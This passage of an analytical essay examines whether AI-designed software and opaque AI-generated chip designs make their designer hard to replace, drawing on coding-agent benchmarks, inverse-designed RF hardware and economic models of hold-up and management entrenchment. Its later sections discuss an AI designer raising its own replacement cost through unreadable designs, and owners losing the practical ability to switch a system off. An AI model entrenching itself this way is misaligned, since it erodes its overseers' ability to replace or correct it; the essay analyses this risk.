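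Another possibility is that the next task in CodeThread builds directly on the agent's code, whereas 55 of the 200 later changes in SWE-Maintain are unrelated to the earlier ones. The evidence doesn't favour this explanation. In an analysis they regard as exploratory, Pan and colleagues found that when an agent's earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed, the agent was more likely to do better on its own code than on the developers'.

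The models also differ, and newer ones may write code that is easier to extend. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested more recent models on chains of 20 requests from 140 projects. In one experiment, an agent had to retry each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. They then compared how often the agent succeeded at the next request when it started from that code and when it started from the developers' code. The difference was less than four percentage points for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 95.9 percent of the time on its own code and 96.5 percent on the developers' code, while the slightly older Opus 5 succeeded 91.2 and 94.8 percent of the time.

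Unchecked mistakes did far more damage. Opus 5 completed 96 percent of requests when none of the earlier requests they built on had failed, and 61 percent when three or more had. Some of that gap arises because failures cluster in difficult projects, but Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents did 9 to 19 points worse when they started from a broken program than when they started the same request from the developers' code.

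The three studies suggest that working code written by an agent lowers the next agent's score by a few points at most, and possibly not at all, while hidden faults lower it much more. But hidden faults give the designer little advantage. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether finished code was correct, the agents were right 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing. If the utility's software contains a fault that nobody has noticed, the designer will probably build on it just as an outside firm would.

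All three studies also start from projects that people designed. In CodeThread, the agent fills in functions whose names and inputs the developers had already chosen, and the instructions list the steps to follow. This leaves little room for an idiosyncratic structure such as the single large number in the utility, whose designer began with an empty folder.

### Decay when the agent chooses the structure

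*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents that freedom. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. An agent writes the first version from scratch and then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior. At each stage the agent sees the code but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

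In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files. The next stage adds two more programming languages, and the last adds another three. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool has to rewrite much of it, while one that kept those rules in a separate module can add the new languages' rules beside them.

The researchers track two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. Each function has a mass:

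mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose the utility's program has one control function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, giving it a mass of 12 × 6 = 72. It also has four small functions, each with a complexity of 3, 16 lines and a mass of 12. Erosion is 72 / 120, or 60 percent. If the designer adds branches for the new pump to the control function until it has a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, its mass rises to 160 and erosion to 77 percent. If the designer instead writes a separate function for the new pump, with a complexity of 8 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 45 percent.

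Agents usually took the first course. Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from about 4 to 24 between the first stage and the last. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240, repeating almost the same block of code for each of seven options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion averaged 34 percent in the human projects and 68 percent in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 19 percent in the human projects and 44 percent in the agents' programs. Erosion also rose over time in 53 percent of the human projects, but more slowly than in the agents' programs. The rates of decay are only roughly comparable, because the human projects addressed different problems and a stage of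 the benchmark is a different amount of work from a step in a project's history.

These habits vary between models and over time. Average erosion fell from 73 percent with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49 percent with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76 percent with Opus 4.7. Giving GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid lowered its average erosion to 21 percent, below that of the human projects, but the model also solved fewer stages (9.2 percent instead of 14.8). Of the three models that received this list, two produced code that started out better but still deteriorated, while GPT-5.4's code improved.

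It is less clear how much this decay would hinder a successor. The cost of each stage more than doubled over the course of a problem, but the programs were also growing, and there were no human-written versions to compare them with. Patel and colleagues found that complexity didn't predict failure, and Pan and colleagues found that no property they measured in an agent's code predicted trouble with the next task. But both studies looked at small pieces of code after one or two changes, so their findings may not apply to a 240-line function after eight changes.

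If the decay matters, it will add to entrenchment, but it will also make the designer's work harder, because each new session has to get through the same tangled branches.

### People taking over AI-assisted code

In all of these experiments, each agent extended its own code or code that people had written. In the "Echoes of AI" trial by Borg and colleagues, people did extend code that others had written with AI, but the trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a small Java web application, about half with an AI assistant. In the second, the other 75 each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase without using AI.

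Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited unassisted code. Individual times varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. The quality of the code the two groups produced didn't differ significantly either. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only a large effect.

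The result is now mainly of historical interest because most of the first group used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and no one handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person still shaped the structure of the code and presumably understood it. The trial shows that AI assistance of that period did not make the next developer's work dramatically harder. The utility can't use it to predict how its engineers would fare with software that an agent designed alone.

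### Separating bad code from designer-specific code

Even a large and certain loss in CodeThread and SWE-Maintain wouldn't show that agent code is harder for others to maintain than for its designer, because the maintainer in both studies is always the author. If Claude struggles with its own code, other maintainers might do as well or better, or they might do considerably worse. In the latter case, the average loss of about 5.5 points in CodeThread would understate the difficulty they face.

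Measuring designer-specificity requires at least two authors, A and B, each of whom maintains both their own code and the other's. The measure is

(A on A's code − B on A's code) − (A on B's code − B on B's code).

With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| Maintainer | A's code | B's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 65% |
| B | 55% | 60% |

A beats B by 15 points on A's code and by 5 points on B's code, so A is probably the better maintainer in general. An owner who saw only the 15-point gap might conclude that B could never replace A. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 10 points, the part that depends on who wrote the code. The subtraction also removes any general difference in difficulty between the two codebases. If A's code were 20 points harder for both maintainers, the result would still be 10.

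The formula gives the same answer if A and B are swapped, because the 10 points are the sum of A's advantage on A's code and B's advantage on B's code. An owner of A's code needs to know the first of these separately, and can find it by also having both maintainers work on code by a third party, such as human developers. If A beats B by 5 points on that code too, A's advantage on A's code accounts for all 10 points. If A beats B by 10 points on that code, each maintainer has a 5-point advantage on its own code.

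Success rates are also only a proxy for what the owner cares about, since two maintainers might both succeed every time while one charges far more. The same subtraction works with costs, where it would remove the part of the price gap that comes from cheap AI labour, because that part would appear on anyone's code.

No published study appears to have run this comparison on finished software. Pan and colleagues say they didn't examine agents building on another agent's work. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agent code, but that would have required recruiting too many developers.

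The closest existing comparison is in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles, then each revised its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could read the puzzle and the draft but couldn't run any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all tests.

| Reviewer | Claude's drafts | GPT's drafts |
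| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT | 82.8% | 84.5% |

The formula gives (91.4 − 82.8) − (89.7 − 84.5) = 3.4 points, a calculation Xiang and colleagues don't make. This is a difference of four puzzles out of 116, which could easily be due to chance. A reviewer could also succeed by returning a correct draft unchanged, which involves no maintenance. The table is therefore at most very weak evidence that models do better with their own code.

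Two experiments on half-finished work come close to comparing every pairing of the model that starts a task with the model that takes over. KC and Budathoki break down success rates for three models that took over Qwen's interrupted work, but that breakdown covers only one starting model. Ganz and colleagues paired a weaker model with a stronger one in both directions, but used a different subset of tasks for each direction, so the four success rates can't be combined in one formula.

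CodeThread could provide the answer with fairly little extra work. Patel and colleagues have released their code and data, and they already have each model's results on its own code and on human code, which can serve as the third party. Someone would still need to give GPT-5 the functions that Claude rewrote, give Claude the functions that GPT-5 rewrote, and rerun the same tests.

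## Opaque designs and hardware that works without an explanation

The utility's engineers could learn to read pump logic packed into one large number, but not the opaque table of 3,000 numbers that decides which pumps to run. The best-documented opaque designs are hardware, and the main recent example is a family of wireless chips.

### From a target response to a finished chip

A wireless chip contains transistors, which amplify or switch signals, and passive structures, which are shaped pieces of metal that need no power supply. The passive structures filter, split and combine signals, and carry them between transistors with as little loss as possible. At tens of gigahertz (billions of cycles per second), how a piece of metal affects a signal depends heavily on its shape. Engineers usually start from a few templates, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust the dimensions. Karahan,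 Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, instead start from the behaviour they want and let software find a shape, an approach called inverse design.

They describe the behaviour with scattering parameters. A port is a place where signals enter or leave the metal. If a wave of amplitude a₁ enters port 1 and nothing enters elsewhere, the wave leaving port 2 has amplitude

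b₂ = S₂₁ a₁,

and |S₂₁|² is the share of the power that gets through. There is one such number for each pair of ports at each frequency.

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a news summary of the research, gives the procedure:

1. The researchers divide a small square of chip into tiles, each of which either has metal or doesn't. The squares range from 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 tiles. A conventional simulator calculates the behaviour of many such patterns.
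2. They train a neural network on these examples to predict behaviour from a picture of the pattern, with a separate network for each size.
3. An engineer states the target response.
4. A search program generates 4,000 random patterns. The network predicts how each would behave, and the program keeps those closest to the target, alters them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeats.
5. A factory makes the winning pattern, and the researchers measure it.

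The network speeds up the search. A square 300 micrometres wide has 225 tiles and therefore 2²²⁵ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, which is too many for any search to try. The search with the network finds a good pattern in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The six minutes don't include the simulations and training done beforehand.

The researchers' chips performed much as the network had predicted. An earlier paper from the same Princeton group, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), gives measurements for an amplifier whose output network came from this kind of search. The amplifier delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts across 30 to 94 gigahertz, at an efficiency of 16 to 24.7 percent.

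Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said of the shapes, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The remark comes from a Princeton announcement that appears in Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025). An ordinary simulator can calculate what any of these shapes will do, but people lack an account of the parts: which patch of metal stores charge, which acts as a coil, and what would happen if someone removed one. Sengupta also said that the software sometimes produces faulty arrangements, which human designers still have to correct.

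The group has since moved from single structures to whole circuits. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs*, a 2025 conference paper, covers amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Sengupta whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". If buyers can set the style, they can choose whether to accept an opaque design and ask how much performance they would lose with a readable one.

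### A circuit that relied on its own chip

Opaque hardware is older than deep learning. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let a search program configure a real chip and scored each attempt by measuring how the chip behaved. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or outside components, although each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second.

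The program kept a population of 50 configurations and tested each for five seconds. It copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and filled the other places by recombining and mutating good ones. After about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked with no visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then froze cells one at a time and found that only 32 mattered. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit work worse. They probably affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which conventional digital design deliberately excludes. Thompson explains that human designers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels, because otherwise they could not follow their own design. The search could work without these restrictions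 because it did not depend on understanding the design.

The circuit worked over the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the run, but made errors at 23.5°C and at 43°C. When Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip, the best configuration lost about 7 percent of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance, which is about seven hours of machine time at five seconds per test. The paper does not report a trial on a second chip, though Thompson expected trouble there.

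Nobody had to understand the circuit to repair it, but the repair required the test equipment, the scoring rule and the search program. The saved population also helped. An owner who had kept only the winning 1,800 bits would have had no spare design when the circuit was damaged.

### An antenna whose requirements changed

In NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, the requirements changed rather than the surroundings. Linden, Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary search to design a bent-wire antenna for the mission. The requirements were all in writing and included two radio frequencies, limits on how much signal could bounce back, a maximum mass of 165 grams, and a minimum signal strength at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical.

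While the antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, which meant the antenna also had to work between 0 and 40 degrees. The old design couldn't do this because its four identical arms were arranged symmetrically, so it sent no signal straight up. The team switched to a single arm without branches, rewrote parts of the scoring formula and ran the search again. Within a month they had designed the new antenna and built a prototype, and tests in a radio-shielded chamber confirmed that it met the requirements.

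The search needed people to steer it. The team understood this kind of antenna well enough to know why four symmetrical arms would fail and which class of shapes to try next, even if they could not have said why a particular wire bent where it did.

Other evidence from the mission suggests the original tool was not essential. According to NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team ran two search programs that represented antennas differently, and built the best design from each. A contractor had also produced a conventional helical antenna for the same mission. A pair of these was 38 percent efficient and took about five months of work, compared with 93 percent and three months for a pair of evolved antennas. NASA could therefore have bought a less efficient antenna from someone who knew nothing about the evolved shape.

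### Copying, regenerating and editing

Maintaining such a part has little in common with maintaining the utility's software. Nobody can rearrange the metal on a finished chip. If one chip fails, the owner orders another from the same layout file, and neither the owner nor the factory needs to know why the design works. If the frequency band changes, or the factory retires its manufacturing process, the engineers specify a new target and generate a new shape.

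Upkeep therefore means maintaining what produced the shape: the trained network, the simulated examples, the search program and the data on the manufacturing process. A few minutes of searching may be enough for a new band within the range the network has learned. A new manufacturing process is harder, because different metal and insulating layers make the same pattern behave differently, and the network's predictions no longer hold. Unless the model carries over, someone has to simulate new examples and train it again. The announcement of a talk by Sengupta at IEEE SSCS, a professional society for chip designers, describes models that are "transferable across process design technologies". The model in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) takes the properties of the insulating material as an input, so a change of material need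 not require a new model.

Regenerating a part's shape also prevents the design from making its designer harder to replace. Agents that extend their own code can keep adding changes to an already overgrown function, but a regenerated shape reuses nothing from the previous one. A provider's advantage can still grow as it accumulates simulations.

Until recently, it seemed that nobody edited these shapes. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, tested whether a general language model could. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the tile pattern as text, along with reference values for a few simple shapes, and disabled all its tools. The model had to describe the pattern as a circuit of familiar components and predict its behaviour. It identified the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, except that it overlooked one isolated tile. Its numerical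 predictions were less accurate. On a scale where 0 is exact and 2 is the largest possible error, it averaged 0.30 on the eight designs found by search, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess. It also placed features about 16 percent too low in frequency.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most 12 tiles and see five simulations. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. In one of them, the model recognised a patch of metal as a plate connected only to ground, and changed two tiles to connect it to the signal path instead. The share of power getting through rose from 83 to 90 percent, close to the 91 percent the model had predicted. A repair run cost about $3.60.

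The model had not designed these shapes, so the experiment is direct evidence that an outsider can work on them. But the experiment was small. Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair once, only in simulation, and didn't check whether random edits would have done as well with the same five simulations. Even so, Sengupta's 2025 remark now needs a qualification, because although people may not be able to read the shapes unaided, a language model can propose an explanation that an engineer can check.

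### What the owner holds

How much an owner depends on the designer of an opaque part is mostly a question of what else came with it.

| The owner holds | Another copy | A new frequency band | A new manufacturing process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The part only | Someone must recover the layout from the chip | Someone must first work out a specification from measurements | Someone must first work out a specification from measurements |
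| The part and its full specification | Any supplier that can meet the specification, perhaps with another shape | Any capable designer, once the owner revises the specification | Any capable designer |
| The whole design tool | The owner, from the stored layout | The owner, in minutes if the network covers the band | The owner, after new simulations and perhaps new training |

An owner can test the part on a bench if it is separate, but inside a finished amplifier the metal connects directly to transistors, so the owner can easily measure only the combination. Even a perfect measurement would not show which features matter, a problem like that of the 47-second pause. If the part blocks signals at 70 gigahertz, that might protect a neighbouring receiver, or it might be an accident of the search that nobody needs. A rival makes the job harder than necessary by reproducing every such feature,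 but may break something by ignoring them.

With the specification, there are more possible successors, because the method is public and several groups can use it or a similar one. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, also combined a trained network with an evolutionary search. Their amplifier, for 1.9 to 2.5 gigahertz, had a measured peak efficiency of 51 to 63 percent. Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, has developed a separate method, and USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that its amplifiers won a best-paper award in 2025. Chenna's designs use several layers of metal, whereas earlier work, including Princeton's, used one, according to Wireless Design Online (2026).

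A successor need not use inverse design. In *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026), a coding agent operated the standard commercial design programs. With some human direction, it designed a transmitter for 240 to 251 gigahertz from recognisable blocks such as a frequency doubler and a bow-tie antenna. The reported performance comes from simulation.

None of these groups set out to replace another group's part, and no one appears to have published a test in which a rival tried to design a substitute from a Princeton chip's specification. The groups work in different frequency bands and with different transistors, so their success shows that the skill is spreading, but not that any of them could match a given part at a similar price. A successor would not have to find the same layout, however. *Algorithmic Design of Nonintuitive On-Chip Multilayered Passive Networks* describes searches that yield several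 distinct layouts with nearly identical performance.

The rival's costs also differ from those of a firm taking over idiosyncratic software. That firm has to learn each program separately. A chip designer's main expense is building a predictor for a manufacturing process, and a designer that already serves other customers on that process already has one.

An owner has the most freedom if it holds the whole tool, but that requires many resources. MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* lists what the Princeton team used: commercial software for simulation and training, a university computing cluster, graphics processors, and an industrial factory's 90-nanometre process. An owner that received the trained network without the means to simulate new examples could change frequency band but could not adapt the part when the factory changed its process. An owner that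 only rents the tool through the provider's website has only the part and perhaps the specification.

### When a part can be replaced without being understood

An opaque design does not make its owner dependent on the AI that designed it if the owner has a complete specification and someone else can design a replacement that meets it. The replacement may be conventional or as opaque as the original, and nobody has to explain the old part because the whole part is replaced.

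Passive metal structures suit this approach unusually well. Their response to a mixture of signals is the sum of their responses to each one, so a single table of scattering parameters predicts their response to any combination at the ports. An engineer can add size, heat and stray radiation to the list and be fairly confident that it is complete. Thompson's circuit is a harder case because it is easy to overlook a condition that matters. The requirement "tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz" leaves out temperature, and the circuit failed on a cool evening with the laboratory windows open.

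Software is harder still, because its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started. Whether tests can serve as a specification for rewriting it is a separate question. The utility's pump table is somewhere in between. An outside firm could discard all 3,000 numbers and search for new ones if it had a simulation of the stations and pipes and a written rule for scoring the results. The rule would need to cover how to weigh electricity use against low reservoir levels, and how much pressure each main can bear. If the provider kept the simulation, the firm would have to survey the network and build its own. If nobody had recorded that one main is weak, the new table could score better than the old one and still burst that main.

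## How the cost of replacing the designer becomes leverage

If an outside firm had to survey the utility's pipes before replacing the pump table, the utility would pay for the survey on top of the other costs of switching.

### Adding up the switching cost

Suppose the provider charges the utility $120,000 a year for maintenance, under a larger contract than in the earlier example, and a rival offers the same service for $80,000. Switching to the rival has a one-off cost with five parts.

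| Part | What the utility pays for | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rediscovering the design | The rival's engineers learn the code and work out the reasons behind it | $50,000 |
| Rebuilding | They rewrite the parts they cannot safely change | $40,000 |
| Testing again | The utility repeats its simulations and a trial at a live station | $30,000 |
| Downtime | Crews run some stations by hand during the changeover | $15,000 |
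| Risk of failure | A 3 percent chance of an accident costing $500,000 | $15,000 |

The total is $150,000. The utility should switch only if

annual saving × years in the planning period > switching cost.

The utility plans five years ahead, so it would save 5 × $40,000 = $200,000 and come out $50,000 ahead. This ignores discounting, which would give less weight to later savings and so favour staying.

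Some of the $150,000 would be needed with any design, because a new maintainer should run a trial on live pumps even if the software is entirely conventional. Missing documentation and unusual construction mostly raise the first two costs.

Suppose the utility puts off the decision and meanwhile approves changes such as a new alarm, a different night schedule and an extra report for the regulator. Each change passes its tests, and each adds $5,000 to the cost of a rival learning, rewriting and testing the system. After ten changes the switching cost is $200,000 and the advantage of switching is gone. No single approval looks important, and the invoices show the price of each change but not what it adds to the switching cost.

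Delay makes matters worse if the software has a fixed end date. If the stations will close in five years and the utility approves five changes in the first year, switching after that year would cost $175,000 and save only $160,000.

The same rule gives the highest annual price the provider can charge before the utility would gain by leaving:

highest price = rival's price + switching cost / years.

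At the start, the most the provider could charge without losing the customer was $80,000 + $150,000 / 5 = $110,000 a year. It was charging more than that, so a well-informed utility would have left. After ten changes, the limit was $120,000, so each approval had raised it by $1,000 a year.

Customers also face costs in leaving an AI provider that are unrelated to any one design. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated conversation history, the setup of coding tools, and the credentials and access rules that connect those tools to other systems. It cites an estimate that moving usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year worldwide, and infers that users pay a premium for reliability, integration and avoiding migration. It adds that customers will leave despite these costs once the price difference is large enough. *When Digitalization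 Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that companies may fit their tests, tools and staff skills to one AI platform, and so come to depend on it to produce software as well as to run it.

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues more optimistically that a company that builds software with AI owns the code and can take it elsewhere, so changing AI providers costs less than leaving a packaged product. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that some vendors also ship tools that import a rival's session records. But in the example above, the utility already owns its code, and most of the $150,000 is the cost of getting someone else to understand and rework it.

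### Hold-up after the deal

The utility could choose among many bidders before it accepted the software. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how competition among many bidders can shrink to dealings between a few parties once one side has made investments that would be worth less elsewhere. This dependence is sometimes obvious from the start and sometimes grows as the supplier learns on the job.

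*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press leased to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the machine. Another publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner still does best to accept. Economists call this hold-up, and it lets the publisher take almost $2,000 a day from the owner, even though the lease was fair and the market was open when they signed it.

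The press owner can also hold up the publisher by inventing high maintenance costs and demanding more than $5,500, because a newspaper that misses a day loses a lot of money. Klein and colleagues note that such claims are hard to disprove in court, and that the threat of delay works even if the contract is enforceable. The utility is in much the same position because its pumps have to run every day.

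People who foresee hold-up invest less in anything that is useful only within the relationship. *Going Headless?* (2026) advises companies that sell specialised AI products through a larger AI platform to limit such investment. If they tailor their product to one platform's formats and ranking system, the platform can later send them less traffic while leaving their agreed share of revenue unchanged. A cautious utility might likewise avoid training its engineers on tools that only its provider uses, even if the training would make them more productive.

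AI systems that negotiate contracts may make hold-up more severe. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a game that earlier researchers had run with people. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then names a price. Human sellers adapted the product in 22 of 53 pairs, but AI sellers never did. The AI sellers had good reason not to, because AI buyers who learned that the seller had already adapted the product offered at most $1,000 for it.

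Every AI seller adapted the product when the contract limited the buyer to purchasing at $15,000 or walking away. When the buyer could decline the $15,000 price and make a new offer, no AI seller adapted, whereas 67 percent of human sellers had. Each game was a single deal, so the agents, unlike a real provider, had no reputation or future business to protect. Even so, a utility that leaves contract renewal to AI agents should not count on a fixed price that either side can reopen.

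### Low prices first, high prices later

Providers also foresee that customers will find it hard to leave, and they may compete for customers by offering a low first price. The simplest model of this appears in Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research on switching costs. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing firms costs the customer s. In the second period, the firm that won the customer can charge

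c₂ + s,

or a tiny amount less, because its rival can't go below c₂ without a loss. Both firms know this beforehand, so competition drives the first price down to

c₁ − s.

The customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, exactly as it would if switching were free.

Suppose the control software costs $300,000 to build and $400,000 to maintain for five years, whichever firm does the work, and switching firms costs $150,000. The winning bidder can charge $550,000 for maintenance, or $110,000 a year, but will have bid only $150,000 to build it. The utility pays $700,000 in total, which equals the cost of building and maintaining the software, so a high maintenance bill alone does not prove that the utility got a bad deal.

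That result holds only if bidders correctly predict the switching cost. If everyone expected $150,000 and later approvals raise it to $200,000, the provider can charge up to $50,000 more over a five-year period, and the utility will have received no discount at the start to offset that increase.

Even accurate predictions leave other problems. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, which leads people to buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. By the same logic, cheap construction and expensive maintenance could lead the utility to order unnecessary features and postpone repairs. Klemperer also reports that most models predict higher profits for firms when customers face switching costs, partly because firms concentrate on their existing customers rather than competing for their rivals'. There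 is little convincing field evidence for the higher profits. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study that supports the narrower claim that incumbents have an advantage. It found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy their next mainframe from their existing supplier, even after the researcher allowed for other reasons to choose it.

Two customers of the coding tool Cursor recently faced steep price rises, and one bargained most of the increase away. An IT consulting firm paid about $200,000 for 800 licences in the year to May, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*. At renewal, Cursor asked for about $1.5 million for the same usage, but the firm negotiated the price down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi faced a price about five times higher than the year before, and its digital chief spoke of moving to Claude Code. These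 customers could threaten to leave because they would be replacing a tool and keeping their code. Vendors are also still competing hard to win and keep customers. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* describes new discounts on AI products from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

A provider can exploit a locked-in customer most easily if it negotiates with each customer separately. If it has to charge everyone the same price, an increase aimed at locked-in customers would also drive away new ones, which limits how much the provider can raise it. An owner that maintains its software with a model sold at a public price per unit of text therefore has some protection that an owner with an individually negotiated maintenance contract lacks.

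### Entrenchment with the owner's money

These models mostly take the switching cost as given, but a designer can raise it. The closest economic model is about company managers. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers invest a company's money in projects they are unusually good at running, because this makes them expensive to replace. The idea applies to anyone who values their job. The paper's examples include a secretary who designs a system of records or computer files that nobody else can easily figure out, and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a new project that only that manager can finish.

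In the model, a manager invests an amount I at a cost of p per unit. B(I) is the profit this brings per unit of managerial ability, before subtracting the cost of the investment. It rises with I, but by less and less. The current manager's ability is α_inc, and that of the best available replacement is α_alt, which is lower. Nobody can resell the assets, and a replacement would not add to them. Before anyone is paid, the firm is worth

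V_inc = α_inc · B(I) − p · I

under the current manager and

V_alt = α_alt · B(I) − p · I

under the replacement. The manager negotiates pay after spending the money. The cost p · I is the same in both cases by then, so it drops out of the comparison, and pay depends only on the remaining gap:

pay = f((α_inc − α_alt) · B(I)).

The function f rises with the gap, but a manager gets less than the full amount of any increase.

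The owners would want the manager to invest until the last unit brings in just what it costs, which is where α_inc · B′(I) = p. The manager, who owns a share β of the firm, instead invests until

β[α_inc · B′(I) − p] + (1 − β) · f′ · (α_inc − α_alt) · B′(I) = 0.

At the owners' preferred level of investment, investing a little more has no effect on the value of the manager's shares but still raises the manager's pay, so the manager keeps investing.

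For a numerical case, let B(I) = 2√I and p = 1, with an ability of 1 for the manager and 0.6 for the replacement. Pay is half the gap in profit. The condition then simplifies to

√I = 1 + 0.2(1 − β) / β.

| Who chooses the investment | Investment | Firm's value before pay | Manager's pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owners | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| A manager with half the shares | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
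| A manager with a tenth of the shares | 7.84 | −2.24 | 1.12 |

The manager with a tenth of the shares gains 0.72 in pay and destroys 3.24 in value. Shleifer and Vishny stress that managers can do enormous damage in pursuit of fairly small rewards. Firing this manager after the money is spent would not help, because the firm earns 5.60 under the manager and keeps 4.48 after pay, but would earn only 3.36 under the replacement. In practice, Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile buyer to step in when profits fall too low.

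The equations treat both abilities as fixed, but the secretary's confusing filing system makes the replacement worse at the job. If α_alt falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the numerical case, with an investment of 1, the manager's pay rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while the firm's value before pay stays at 1.00. Even a manager who owned half the firm would gain from this. The pump logic packed into one large number resembles the secretary's files, since the stations run as well as they would with conventional code.

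In Shleifer and Vishny's model, managers invest too much in assets specific to themselves because they spend the shareholders' money and later benefit from the shareholders' dependence on them. The hold-up argument predicts too little specific investment, because the press owner spends their own money and fears that the publisher will exploit them. The utility could have both problems at once if it trains its engineers too little on the provider's tools while paying for code that only the provider's system can maintain cheaply.

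A manager's strengths are often a good reason to invest in a particular area, and Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments based on those strengths probably benefit shareholders. They also admit that it would be extremely hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers just do what they enjoy. An AI designer's motives are uncertain too, but an unreadable design raises the cost of replacing the designer whether or not anyone intended it to.

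### What takes the place of pay

An AI system draws no salary, so the designer and the provider split the manager's role: the designer chooses the software's structure, and the provider collects the money. Higher maintenance prices are the closest equivalent of the manager's pay, but they give the designer a reason to entrench itself only if the provider's interests somehow affect how the designer works.

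The provider also owns no part of the utility, so β is zero. The first part of the condition disappears and the second is positive at every level of investment, so the model sets no limit on investment. Any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the utility's approvals or the provider's reputation with other customers. The billing method also matters, because the provider pays for unnecessary work under a fixed price, while the utility pays for it under usage-based billing, as the shareholders do in the model.

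Continued use of the AI system is another possible reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and physical ability to switch off a system but have no workable alternative. The utility could cancel its contract tomorrow, but it would then have nobody to adapt the software to the new pump. Even so, the provider may retire the model that wrote the software.

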